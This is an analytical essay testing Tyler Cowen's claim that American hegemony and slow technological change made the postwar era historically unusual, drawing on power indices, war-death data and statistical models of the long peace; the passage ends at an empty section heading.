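# How historically unusual the postwar American security order and slow technological change were

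## The claim and what "unusual" means

The postwar American security order is the system of alliances, overseas bases, defence guarantees and military superiority through which the United States has shaped international security since 1945. It took form after two world wars in thirty years. In the eight decades since, the world's strongest states have not fought a large, direct war with one another, with the arguable exception of Korea. Many economists think technology has changed daily life less over roughly the last five decades than it did for people born around 1900, who saw electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics arrive. Political scientists have mostly studied the peace, and economists the technology.

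The economist Tyler Cowen joined the two subjects in a March 2023 blog post on Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He writes that two features of the world have held for his entire life and a little longer. One is American hegemony over much of the world, together with relative physical safety for Americans. The other is the absence of "truly radical technological change". He argues that virtually everyone has lived in a bubble "outside of history", except readers old enough to remember the Second World War and those drafted into the wars in Korea or Vietnam.

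Cowen is certain that the period of slow technological change is over, because he regards AI as a transformational advance. He is unsure whether American hegemony is over too. It is under strain, and much depends on Ukraine and Taiwan. He expects faster technological change to do more good than harm, but he does not extend that optimism to a loss of American power. His main precedent is the printing press, which he credits with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions and also connects with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw these effects, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He concludes that there is no "ongoing stasis" option, using "stasis" to mean the combination of American dominance and slow technological change. If that stasis is ending whatever anyone does, he sees the remaining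 question as whether people get something in return for losing it. He adds that AI might extend American hegemony a little, since Americans lead in the field, and that waiting could mean getting a Chinese version of the technology.

As a chain of steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States was dominant, and Americans were safe.
2. Such a period is rare in history.
3. Technology changed slowly.
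4. Slow change of that kind is rare too.
5. Both conditions will end, and AI will end the slow change.
6. Americans should therefore go ahead with AI.

Cowen defends very little of this in the post itself. He assumes his readers will recognise American dominance and slow technological change, and he uses a single phrase, about living outside history, to claim that both are rare. He gives no figures or comparison period. The brevity is understandable because he has written about these themes at book length, but a reader who wants to check the claim has to supply the comparisons.

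Cowen also states step 5 more confidently at the end of the post than at the start. Early on, he says that he does not know whether American hegemony will unravel. In his conclusion, he says that the stasis, which he defines there as both features, "is going to end anyway". A charitable reading is that the stasis ends as soon as either feature does. On that reading, though, the argument depends entirely on the technological feature, and AI is what ends it. A country that held AI back might then keep its calm for longer, unless something else ended it first. Cowen names other possible causes (biomedicine, Chinese AI, a failure of American power in Ukraine or Taiwan) but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Step 6 depends on those estimates, and it also drew sharp replies on risk, including Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

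Cowen predicted an end to the calm before he became interested in chatbots. His 2017 book, *The Complacent Class*, dated a slowdown in technological progress from the 1970s and a "social stasis" from the early to mid-1980s. By "stasis" he meant Americans' own habits, such as moving house less often and marrying people more like themselves, which differs from his use of the word in 2023. He predicted that disorder would return at home and abroad, and he thought a cyclical model of history would outperform one of steady progress. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes these passages in *Cowen On Complacency* on Overcoming Bias, objected that Cowen didn't give the cycles' length, their driving force or any past case he considered similar. A reviewer at Econlib (2017) found the chapter on cycles the least convincing part of the book. A review in LSE Review of Books (2017) criticized the book's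 timing, because the era Cowen described already looked finished with a new administration in Washington.

So Cowen did not invent step 5 to suit AI, which is to his credit. But the earlier version shows how loose the prediction is. In 2017 he already expected the calm to end, for reasons unrelated to language models, and he gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to disprove.

### The terms

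A great power is a state that can fight any other state on roughly equal terms and has interests beyond its own region. It does not need an economy as large as its rivals'. The Cato Institute counts Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as great powers because they could "make a good showing" against the leading states, though none was the leader's economic peer. Lind (2024) used an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 and found that many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of America's GDP, yet it sustained a rivalry with the United States for decades.

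The long peace is the absence of direct large-scale war between great powers since 1945. Some scholars start it in 1953, because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea and China may already have counted as a great power. The Vietnam War killed enormous numbers of people but did not end the long peace, because the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other there.

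A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules between states without ruling the others. The encyclopedia entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* gives the twentieth-century United States as its example. American officials, for instance, did the most to design the monetary system created at Bretton Woods in 1944, which tied other currencies to the dollar, and Britain and France joined it without becoming American possessions. Some scholars define hegemony much more strictly. For Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, a hegemon controls the external behaviour of every other state, and the United States has never come close to that. Cowen's phrase "over much of the world" makes sense only with the looser definition.

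Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which only one state is a first-rank great power. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) distinguishes this distribution of resources from hegemony, which is a relationship, because a state can have overwhelming means and still fail to get its way. The paper defines a pole as a state that holds an especially large share of the world's capabilities and excels in every component of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and competent institutions. It reports that scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

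The late 1940s are hard to classify. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, and war had devastated every other major economy. But Monteiro does not call the years 1945 to 1949 unipolar, because the Soviet Union had clear superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. He treats Napoleonic France the same way, because it dominated the continent but could not match the British navy. The United States was therefore a hegemon among its allies during the Cold War, within a bipolar world. Cowen uses "American hegemony" for both that period and the very different one after the Soviet collapse.

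The usual measure of technological change is total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens makes five percent more bread, its TFP has risen by five percent. The measure is imperfect because a better shift rota raises it just as a better oven design does, and a free service that people value highly may barely affect it.

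A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Electricity, for example, replaced gas lamps and steam-driven shafts, and then made refrigerators, radio and computers possible. Cowen never says what would make a change "truly radical". A workable definition is change that remakes how most people live and work, or how states fight, within one or two generations. The definition includes war because nuclear-armed missiles changed it a great deal but had little effect on household life. People could still disagree about which changes qualify. Someone who grew up with a landline telephone and now does an entire job online may wonder why computing doesn't.

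### Unusual compared with what

Whether a period is unusual depends on the baseline, the stretch of history it is compared with, and changing the baseline can reverse the answer. Monteiro found in 2011 that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since 1989. Those twenty-two unipolar years made up less than a tenth of American history but contained more than a quarter of the country's total time at war, so they look unusually warlike compared with the rest of American history. They also contained no war between great powers, so they look unusually peaceful compared with Europe from 1914 to 1945. Both comparisons are sound, but the first counts American wars and the second counts only wars between great powers.

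Three baselines matter for Cowen's argument, and he starts with a single lifetime. He was born in 1962, and American hegemony has lasted all his life. His lifetime therefore cannot show that hegemony is rare, because it includes no period without hegemony for comparison. It can show only that people have come to take hegemony for granted, which is a claim about psychology and part of what Cowen wants to establish.

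Another baseline is the period since about 1800, which has the best records on war and economic growth. The 78 years from 1945 to Cowen's post make up 35 percent of it, so a condition that lasted throughout them is not rare in the sense of taking up few years. It could still be one of a kind, but two centuries have room for only a few stretches that long, which is weak evidence of what normally happens.

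Those 78 years are under two percent of the about five thousand years of recorded history, but by that standard nearly any arrangement that lasts eighty years is rare. The comparison also stretches the concept of unipolarity, which presupposes a system of formally equal states. Monteiro therefore excludes Rome, Persia and imperial China, because they were empires. If the legal form matters less, there are plenty of cases in which one power dominated its known world.

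Cowen relies on one of these baselines at each step of his argument without saying so. In step 1, on dominance and safety, he uses an American lifetime. Step 2, on the rarity of that dominance, seems to be a claim about all of recorded history, since his contrasts are Genghis Khan and the seventeenth century. The scholarly support covers a shorter period. Ikenberry and colleagues call a world with one superpower "unprecedented in the modern era" and describe America's military lead as unique since the seventeenth century. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called a unipolar world "not normal" and an "anomaly" in a January 2025 interview quoted in the Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World*, but he was talking about the aftermath of the Cold War, a shorter period than the one Cowen has in mind.

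Step 3, that technology changed slowly, makes sense only relative to the period since 1800, and really only to the century or so before 1970. Technology has changed quickly since 1970 compared with the tenth century. Step 4 needs the same baseline, because slow change was normal over recorded history, and most people at the end of their lives still used tools their grandparents would have recognised. Cowen's own examples, fire and the printing press, suggest a longer baseline, but that would reverse step 4. Of the three baselines, only the one that begins around 1800 allows both the peace and the slow technological change to count as unusual, and it contains very few comparable periods.

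To support step 5, the prediction that the calm will end, Cowen would need a set of earlier calm periods and a record of how long each lasted, and he gives neither. For step 6, he judges change over centuries. He says that anyone redoing world history would "take the printing press in a heartbeat", which is probably right for a reader who can look back on more than five hundred years of benefits. A German villager in the 1630s, halfway through the Thirty Years' War, might have answered differently. People deciding about AI now are in a position closer to the villager's, because they will live through the transition and may not see the long-run gains.

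### Which years

The features that Cowen groups together did not begin at the same time, and scholars disagree about whether some of them have ended. The end of unipolarity is the most contested date. Lind argues that China has become a superpower and that the world is bipolar again, and she cites the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong, who dates the change to 2019. In *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), she maintained that there are only two great powers. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, accepts that the United States is still the strongest state but argues that this does not make the world unipolar.

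| Feature | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| No direct large-scale war between great powers | 1945, or 1953 if China counts as a great power in the Korean War | Still holds |
| American hegemony over much of the world, with a Soviet rival | 1945 | 1991 |
| Slower productivity growth | About 1970 | Disputed; Cowen expects AI to end it |
| A single superpower | 1991 | 2019 for Yan, by 2024 for Lind, not yet for Brooks and Wohlforth in 2023 |

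The long peace, slow productivity growth and a single superpower first coincided in 1991. The combination lasted 28 years if it ended in 2019, as Yan's dating implies, or 32 if it continued until Cowen wrote his post. Either way, it covers about half of his life up to that post and well under half of the period since 1945.

A more generous count includes American hegemony within a bipolar world, not only the period with a single superpower. The two features then overlap for some fifty years, starting around 1970. This is still shorter than the "entire life, and a bit more" in the Marginal Revolution post, because Cowen's own 2017 book dates the technological slowdown to the 1970s, when he was already at school. He could reply that the 1960s brought rapid improvement without radical change, but then the productivity slowdown would no longer be evidence for his second feature, and he would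 need another measure of radical change.

Thirty years is also very little to generalise from. Monteiro declined to test his theory of unipolarity systematically, partly because the unipolar era, then about two decades old, was too short, and the ten or so years since have not changed that much. The long peace and the productivity slowdown are easier to examine separately than as halves of a single stasis, because the long peace covers more years and there are productivity statistics for every year.

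## How dominant the United States was and how safe Americans were

Cowen's argument begins with two claims, that the United States was dominant and that Americans were safe. Political scientists don't agree on how to measure dominance. Most compare countries' economic output, military budgets, or scores on an index that combines several kinds of resources. The United States was far ahead on all of these in 1945, but which country leads today depends on the measure.

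### Measuring national power

In *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that the United States produced 27 percent of world output in 1950 and 22 percent in both 1973 and 1998. The table omits 1945, when the share was almost certainly higher because the German and Japanese economies were in ruins. The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* gives the same shares, plus 19 percent for 1913, and calls it surprising that America's economic weight changed so little over the century.

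The American share of world output was flat from 1973 to 1998, even though the Soviet Union collapsed during that period and left the United States as the only superpower. The Soviet share fell, from 9 percent in 1973 to 3 percent for the successor states combined in 1998. A country's share of world output is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a rival.

The American share of world output also depends on the exchange rate used. Maddison used purchasing power parity, which values the same haircut equally in Chicago and Shanghai. On that basis, the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 give the United States about 15 percent of world output and China nearly 20. At market exchange rates, the American economy is larger than China's and still produces a little over a quarter of world output. Market rates better measure what a government can buy abroad, while purchasing power parity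 better measures what it can get from its own soldiers and shipyards.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), the usual source for military budgets, put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total and 2.8 times China's estimated $336 billion. A year earlier the ratio was 3.2, and the American share was 4.3 percentage points higher. The share fell because many other countries spent more while American spending dropped by 7.5 percent in real terms. That drop was mainly in military aid, which SIPRI counts in the donor's budget. Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026) reported that President Trump had halted new financial military aid to Ukraine. The halt explains less of the longer trend, in which Chinese spending grew by 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025 and American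 spending by 11 percent. China also spends only 1.7 percent of its GDP on its military, against America's 3.1 percent. At the American rate, its budget would be around $610 billion.

SIPRI uses market exchange rates, which probably understate what China gets for its money. American analysts had the opposite problem during the Cold War. In the late 1970s the CIA estimated the cost of Soviet forces at American prices and concluded that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States. Critics pointed out that this method valued millions of badly paid Soviet conscripts at American wages.

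The best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that covers 1816 to 2022. It takes six resources, works out each state's share of the world total for a given year, and averages the shares:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military personnel + military expenditure, each as a share of the world total) ÷ 6

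On this index, the United States held about 38 percent of world capability in 1945. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, and China did so in the 1990s. Version 4.0 of the data, which runs through 2007, gave China 19.9 percent and the United States 14.2 percent.

Hardly anyone in the 1990s thought that China was the stronger country. The result comes from what the index counts. In 2022 China made about 54 percent of the world's crude steel and the United States about 4 percent, so steel alone added 0.09 to China's score and less than 0.01 to America's. Steel was a fair stand-in for tanks and warships in 1945, but the index has no component for semiconductors, satellites or nuclear warheads. A single wrong entry can also distort a score. When Correlates of War corrected a typing error in the number of Russian soldiers in 2000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11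 to 0.05.

### Size and efficiency

The political scientist Michael Beckley objected to all of these measures in *The Power of Nations* (2018). They count a country's gross resources, he argued, and ignore what it spends on feeding, policing and defending its own people. A poor country with a huge population can produce a great deal and have little left over to use against anyone. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person, so that the first number stands for size and the second for efficiency. (The product is the same as GDP squared divided by population.)

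His example of Britain and China shows how much this changes. By GDP, China looks nearly twice as strong as Britain in 1870, at about $190 billion to Britain's roughly $100 billion (Maddison's figures, in 1990 dollars). But China had some 358 million people and Britain 31 million.

| 1870 | GDP | GDP per person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $100 billion | $3,190 | 320 trillion |
| China | $190 billion | $530 | 101 trillion |

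Only the ratio of the products is meaningful, and it puts Britain ahead of China by more than three to one. That fits events much better, since a British and French force had marched into Beijing in 1860 and burned the emperor's Summer Palace.

Beckley's measure works less well for the First Opium War, a generation earlier. On Maddison's figures, China still scored more than twice as high as Britain in 1820. If both economies had changed at a constant rate between 1820 and 1870, the two countries would have scored about the same in 1840, when Britain was winning the war. But much of China's decline came after 1850, with the Taiping Rebellion, so China probably still scored higher when it lost. Steamships and naval guns decided the war, and no formula based on GDP measures them directly.

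Beckley's product shows a larger American lead over rivals than CINC does, but the size of that lead again depends on the prices used. The Soviet Union reached about 16 percent of the American level in 1973. China in 2025 is at roughly a tenth at market exchange rates and more than 40 percent at purchasing power parity. The Soviet figure also uses purchasing power, so the second Chinese figure is the fairer match, and it makes China a much closer competitor than the Soviet Union was. Beckley concludes that the American lead over China is larger than most people suppose. That may well be right, but his formula alone can't settle how large the lead is.

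### Britain at its height

Britain is the obvious precedent for a liberal, seafaring power with worldwide interests, but its share of world output was never close to America's postwar share. In 1870 Britain produced 9 percent of the world total, a third of the share the United States had in 1950, and the United States already produced almost as much as Britain.

That comparison leaves out the British empire. Adding India, which Britain ruled, raises the 1870 figure to 21 percent. This overstates British power, because most Indian output went to keeping a very poor population alive, but Indian taxes did pay for an army that Britain used well beyond India. The gap is a little narrower in manufacturing. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain made 23 percent of the world's manufactures in 1880 and the United States 45 percent in 1953.

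The bigger difference between Britain and the United States was on land. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), counted 367,000 British soldiers and sailors in 1880, compared with 791,000 for Russia and 543,000 for France. Britain could keep any rival's fleet out of the Channel but could not impose terms on a continental army. The two countries look similar only on CINC, which puts Britain at about a third of world capability in 1816. But the dataset excludes China until 1860, so Britain's share is calculated from a much smaller total.

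In 1950, the United States had a larger economic lead than Britain ever did. Whether the United States had a larger military lead depends on the period, and this is the subject of the debate over unipolarity.

### One superpower or two

When the Soviet Union fell, many scholars expected American primacy to be brief. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that other states would build up their strength to counter the United States, and that it would become one of several great powers sometime between 2000 and 2010.

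In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the United States was the first leading state in modern history with a decisive lead in every component of power: economic, military, technological and geographical. He expected the lead to last, largely because of geography. Any state hoping to match America would be in Eurasia, close to other strong states. If China armed, it would frighten Japan, India and Russia long before it frightened the United States, and they would have reason to side with Washington. Members of a coalition against the United States would have to overcome the same suspicions of one another. Oceans separate America from other strong states, so its power alarms them less than the same power would in the middle of Europe.

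Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks wrote in a 2002 essay, *American Primacy in Perspective*, that earlier leading states had been great naval and commercial powers or great land powers, but never both. Even at its peak, Britain faced France and Russia, which had larger armies and spent more on them. Wohlforth and Brooks placed the United States of the early Cold War in the same category because it led at sea, in the air and in industry, while the Soviet Union was better able to seize territory in Eurasia.

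That last point is awkward for Cowen because it comes from the scholars who rate American power most highly. If they are right, full American dominance started around 1991, when Cowen was 29. Before that, the Soviet Union set hard limits on what the United States could do. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, American leaders who had talked of liberating Eastern Europe did not intervene. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had around 40,000 nuclear warheads to America's 23,000, although its economy was less than half the size of America's. Kenneth Waltz's influential *Theory of International Politics* (1979) described the period as a world of two powers.

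Cowen's looser claim of American hegemony "over much of the world" still fits Western Europe, Japan and most of Latin America in those decades. But the calm he remembers depended on Soviet restraint as well as American strength.

No peer had appeared by Layne's deadline, which counts in Wohlforth's favour. Wohlforth's forecast that American dominance would last has held up only partly. By 2023 he and Brooks accepted that America's lead had shrunk over the previous twenty years, but they maintained that China was still clearly behind and every other country was far behind both. Much of their remaining disagreement with Lind, who counts China as a superpower, is about the threshold for being one. China easily meets the Cold War standard, under which a state with less than half of America's output was a full rival. Wohlforth's standard also requires the ability to fight on a large scale far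 from a country's own coast, which China has little experience of doing.

### The order in late 2026

American military capability has declined relative to China's but has not collapsed. Worldwide totals overstate the American advantage, because the United States divides its forces among several regions while China can concentrate on the waters around Taiwan. In 2025, according to SIPRI, China tested prototypes of two sixth-generation combat aircraft, and it aims to finish modernising its armed forces by 2035. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from around 600 in 2024. The United States remains the only country that can fight a large war on another continent. Whether it could win one in the Taiwan Strait with losses that Americans would accept is much less clear than it was in 1996, when President Clinton sent two carrier groups towards the island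 to warn China off.

American willingness to defend others has changed faster. The National Security Strategy that the White House released in December 2025 rejects the post-Cold War goal of lasting American domination and says the United States will no longer hold up the world order "like Atlas". It puts the Western Hemisphere first, says Europe should take the main responsibility for its own defence, and calls for NATO to stop expanding. Deterring a war over Taiwan is still a priority, and SIPRI links continued American investment in submarines to that aim.

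The dispute over Greenland was a worse problem for NATO than any strategy paper. In January 2026 Trump, who wanted the United States to acquire the island from the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO, threatened to impose tariffs on Denmark and seven other European NATO allies until they gave way. Within days he ruled out using force, announced the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general and withdrew the tariff threat. No treaty changed, but a defence guarantee works only if allies and enemies believe in it, and for a few days European governments had to consider a threat to an ally's territory from the United States, the country that guaranteed their defence.

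However, some developments in 2025 supported the NATO alliance. At their summit in The Hague in June, NATO's members pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. Trump endorsed the alliance's mutual defence clause there, after casting doubt on it on the flight over. In December Congress restricted any cut that would leave fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days.

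European military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025, and Germany went above 2 percent of GDP for the first time since 1990. Japan's military spending as a share of GDP was its highest since 1958. Taiwan promised to reach 5 percent of GDP by 2030 after Trump asked for 10 percent. American presidents had demanded for decades that allies spend more, so these increases may be a success for burden-sharing. But the same governments would also spend more if they expected to fight without American help, and some of their leaders have said as much.

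Small Wars Journal's *SIPRI Yearbook 2026* (2026) argues that the institute's annual survey confirms that the post-Cold War security architecture is collapsing. Some of its evidence, such as the decline of UN-style peace operations, concerns the American order only indirectly. The end of New START is more directly relevant. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

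It seems premature to call the alliances themselves "collapsing". In 2023, Cowen worried that American power might fail in Ukraine or Taiwan. But the United States still has most of the means to uphold its order, and the larger doubt now is whether its government wants to.

### American war deaths

Cowen's claim about safety is easier to test. The table shows official counts of American military deaths in each war as a share of the population, which comes from a census taken during or close to the war.

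| War | American military deaths | Population | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 405,000 | 132 million (1940) | 0.31%, or 1 in 330 |
| Korea | 36,600 | 151 million (1950) | 0.024%, or 1 in 4,100 |
| Vietnam | 58,200 | 203 million (1970) | 0.029%, or 1 in 3,500 |
| Iraq and Afghanistan | about 7,000 | 309 million (2010) | 0.002%, or 1 in 44,000 |

The Korean and Vietnam wars each killed less than a tenth as large a share of Americans as the Second World War did. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan together killed less than a hundredth as large a share, over almost twenty years. By this measure, Cowen is right that Americans after 1945 were relatively safe from war, and those who came of age after the Vietnam War were safer still.

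National averages don't show who bore the risk. About 27 million American men reached draft age during the Vietnam War, and there was roughly one American death in the war for every 460 of them, not far from the rate for the whole population in the Second World War. Cowen allows for this by excluding men drafted into Korea or Vietnam from his bubble. The exclusion should probably be wider, because millions more spent years planning their studies, marriages and jobs around a possible call-up, and many volunteers enlisted to avoid being drafted on worse terms.

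The draft ended in 1973, when Cowen was eleven. After that, the government could fight long wars without asking anything of most households, and the Americans who died in them came from a small volunteer force. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for much of the period after 1989, but a family with nobody in the military could easily ignore it. This accounts for a good part of the feeling of living outside history.

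Death counts also leave out wars that nearly happened. In October 1962, when Cowen was nine months old, American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Americans of that period avoided nuclear war, but that does not mean they faced little danger.

### What hegemony had to do with it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Cowen's post, agreed that Americans were physically safe but denied that hegemony was a major reason. He credited other advances and a willingness to give up a great deal for safety, a willingness he thinks has gone much too far. He also thinks people were living in history by any reasonable standard in the spring of 2020, because daily life had seldom changed so much so quickly.

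Comparing causes of death supports him. Road accidents killed about 54,600 Americans in 1972, nearly as many as died in the whole Vietnam War. Covid had killed more than 1.1 million by the spring of 2023, or about 0.34 percent of the population, a slightly larger share than died in the Second World War. Each war death took more years of life, though, because the war mostly killed men in their twenties and Covid mostly killed the old. Better medicine and safer cars reduced an ordinary American's chance of an early death far more than any change in foreign policy after 1945.

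The period between the end of the Civil War in 1865 and American entry into the First World War in 1917 fits Cowen's argument even less well. The United States was not a hegemon outside its own region then. Its largest foreign wars in those years, against Spain and then in the Philippines, killed around 6,600 Americans, or 0.009 percent of the population in 1900. That is about a third of the rate for Korea or Vietnam. Two oceans and weak neighbours kept Americans safe from foreign enemies long before the country had bases in Germany and Japan. Hegemony also added some risk, because the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam to protect its position and its allies.

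Cowen could reasonably answer that the half-century of safety before 1917 ended in two world wars, and that an America that stays out of other continents' conflicts may eventually have to fight a much bigger war there. If American power prevented a third world war, it saved far more American lives than were lost in Korea and Vietnam. The case for hegemony then depends on a war that never took place, and the table of deaths cannot show whether American power prevented it.

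### People outside the calm

Cowen describes only Americans as safe in his first feature, but he then writes that "virtually all of us" have lived outside history. That is false for much of Asia. The Korean War killed roughly two to three million people, most of them Koreans, on a peninsula of about 30 million. American bombing flattened most of the North's cities.

Using household surveys, the demographers Charles Hirschman, Samuel Preston and Vu Manh Loi estimated that about one million Vietnamese died in the war between 1965 and 1975. The Vietnamese government's figure, for a longer period, is around three million. Even the lower estimate is about 2.5 percent of the population, nearly ninety times the American death rate in the same war. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge took power in 1975 after years of civil war and American bombing, and between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth of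 the population or more, died under their rule.

The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin, in *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018), puts the death toll of the period's violent conflicts at more than 20 million. Most died along Asia's southern rim, from Korea and China through Indochina and South Asia to the Middle East. Local causes drove many of these wars, so the superpowers were not responsible for all of the deaths. But the United States and the Soviet Union armed one side or the other in many of them, and each accepted fighting in Asia that it worked hard to avoid in Germany.

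Wealth alone did not determine which countries were safe. South Korea was one of the poorest countries in the world when the Korean War stopped in 1953, and it has had an American security guarantee and no full-scale war since. South Vietnam also had American protection until 1973, but it fell to the North two years later. A Vietnamese child born in 1962, the same year as Cowen, was two when American aircraft first bombed the North, thirteen when Saigon fell, and still a teenager when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and China invaded Vietnam.

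## Whether the long peace reflects a change or chance

Despite the killing in Asia, the long peace between the great powers held. Scholars disagree about whether war became less likely or the odds stayed the same and the world was lucky. A die that shows no six in ten throws may be loaded, but a fair die will also show none about 16% of the time. Any test of the long peace therefore needs a model of what chance alone would produce.

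### Richardson's model

The standard model of when wars start and how large they become comes from the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. According to *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018), his data covered 315 conflicts between 1820 and 1949, each with more than 300 deaths.

Richardson argued that wars start at random times, following a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long the world has been at peace. Random events bunch together and leave long gaps, and people tend to see a pattern in both. Between 1823 and 2003, a new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, but the gaps ranged from zero to 18 years.

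On size, he argued that war deaths follow a power law. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), writes it like this, where x is the number of battle deaths:

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for all x above some minimum

Clauset estimates the exponent α at 1.53, close to the 1.5 that Richardson found by hand. At that value, the number of wars of at least a given size falls by a factor of about 3.4 each time that size goes up tenfold. Out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, around 30 would have at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least ten million.

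Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than in quantities like height. Clauset imagines a United States where heights follow a power law but have the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass many tiny ones before meeting a giant, and could easily conclude that giants had died out.

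War sizes are similarly lopsided. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The death toll of any half-century depends mostly on whether it includes one of the few enormous wars. Most half-centuries without one look peaceful, even if the chance of such a war never changed.

Richardson did not explain why war sizes should follow this pattern. A likely reason is escalation, which Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, using yearly death counts for conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. The most common result was no change, partly because some of the yearly figures are a total spread evenly over several years. Otherwise, a civil war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times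 less deadly. Repeated multiplication like this produces a few gigantic wars and many small ones. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. If escalation works this way, a quiet period may contain wars that could have become enormous but by chance did not.

Richardson's model is stationary, meaning its rules never change, so any apparent trend it produces is due to chance. Richardson thought the variations he saw might be "merely random". He died in 1953, too early to test the model on the long peace.

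### Clauset's test

Clauset did that with the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data that began between 1823 and 2003. He first checked whether the model fits. The power law holds for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and smaller wars depart from it slightly. The gaps between wars are consistent with a Poisson process.

Clauset then defined a "large" war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He dates each war by the year it started, so the Second World War belongs to the earlier period, even though most of its fighting took place in the years he counts as the peace.

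To find out how surprising the later period is, he simulated history many times, keeping each war's real starting date but drawing its size at random from the 95 real ones. In 62 percent of the simulations, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. A peace like the one since 1940 would therefore be unsurprising in a record of this length, even if nothing changed in 1945.

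The violence before the long peace was more unusual than the peace itself, but not extremely rare. Ten of the 19 earlier large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and about 11 percent of the simulations had a cluster at least that dense.

Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last before chance became a poor explanation. He projected the postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years forward and compared it with simulations that assumed no change. The difference became statistically significant, at the usual 5 percent level, only after about 100 more years. If no large wars occurred after 2003, it would become significant just a few decades sooner.

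### Four answers from the same wars

A simpler calculation seems to contradict Clauset. At the pre-1940 rate of one large war every 6.2 years, about 10.3 should have started in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. In a Poisson process with an expected number λ, the chance of exactly k wars is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ at 10.3, the probability of five or fewer wars is about 6 percent. That is a tenth of Clauset's figure and nearly low enough for many researchers to reject chance as the explanation.

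The 6 percent and 62 percent figures differ partly because the first uses the rate of large wars before 1940, whereas Clauset's simulations draw war sizes from the whole record, including the quiet years after 1940. Over the whole record there was a large war every 7.5 years on average. At that rate, about 8.5 would be expected in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer rises from 6 to 15 percent. Most of the remaining difference arises because 15 percent is the chance that one particular 64-year stretch, fixed in advance, would be so quiet, while 62 percent is the chance that at least one such stretch occurs somewhere in 181 years.

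The pre-1940 rate also depends heavily on the world wars. Excluding the years from 1914 on leaves nine large wars in 91 years, or one every 10.1 years, and at that rate the long peace looks quite normal.

| What is being calculated | Years per large war | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–2003 at the rate of 1823–1939 | 6.2 | 6% |
| 1940–2003 at the rate of the whole record | 7.5 | 15% |
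| 1940–2003 at the rate of 1823–1913 | 10.1 | 39% |
| Any stretch of 64 years or more in the record (Clauset's simulation) | 7.5 | 62% |

Which is right depends on why people chose 1940 or 1945 as the dividing line. If they chose it because they noticed a quiet period, the calculation should allow for all the other quiet periods they might have noticed. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo makes this objection in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods. He compares reasoning about the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

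But 1945 was also the year of the first atomic bombs and the beginning of the American security order, so someone who knew nothing about later wars might still have chosen it as a starting point. To that extent, it is fair to use a window fixed in advance, and 62 percent overstates how well chance explains the peace. The choice of rate matters just as much, because the years since 1945 are rather surprising only to a reader who considers 1914 to 1945 a normal part of history rather than a catastrophe of its own.

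### Looking for a break

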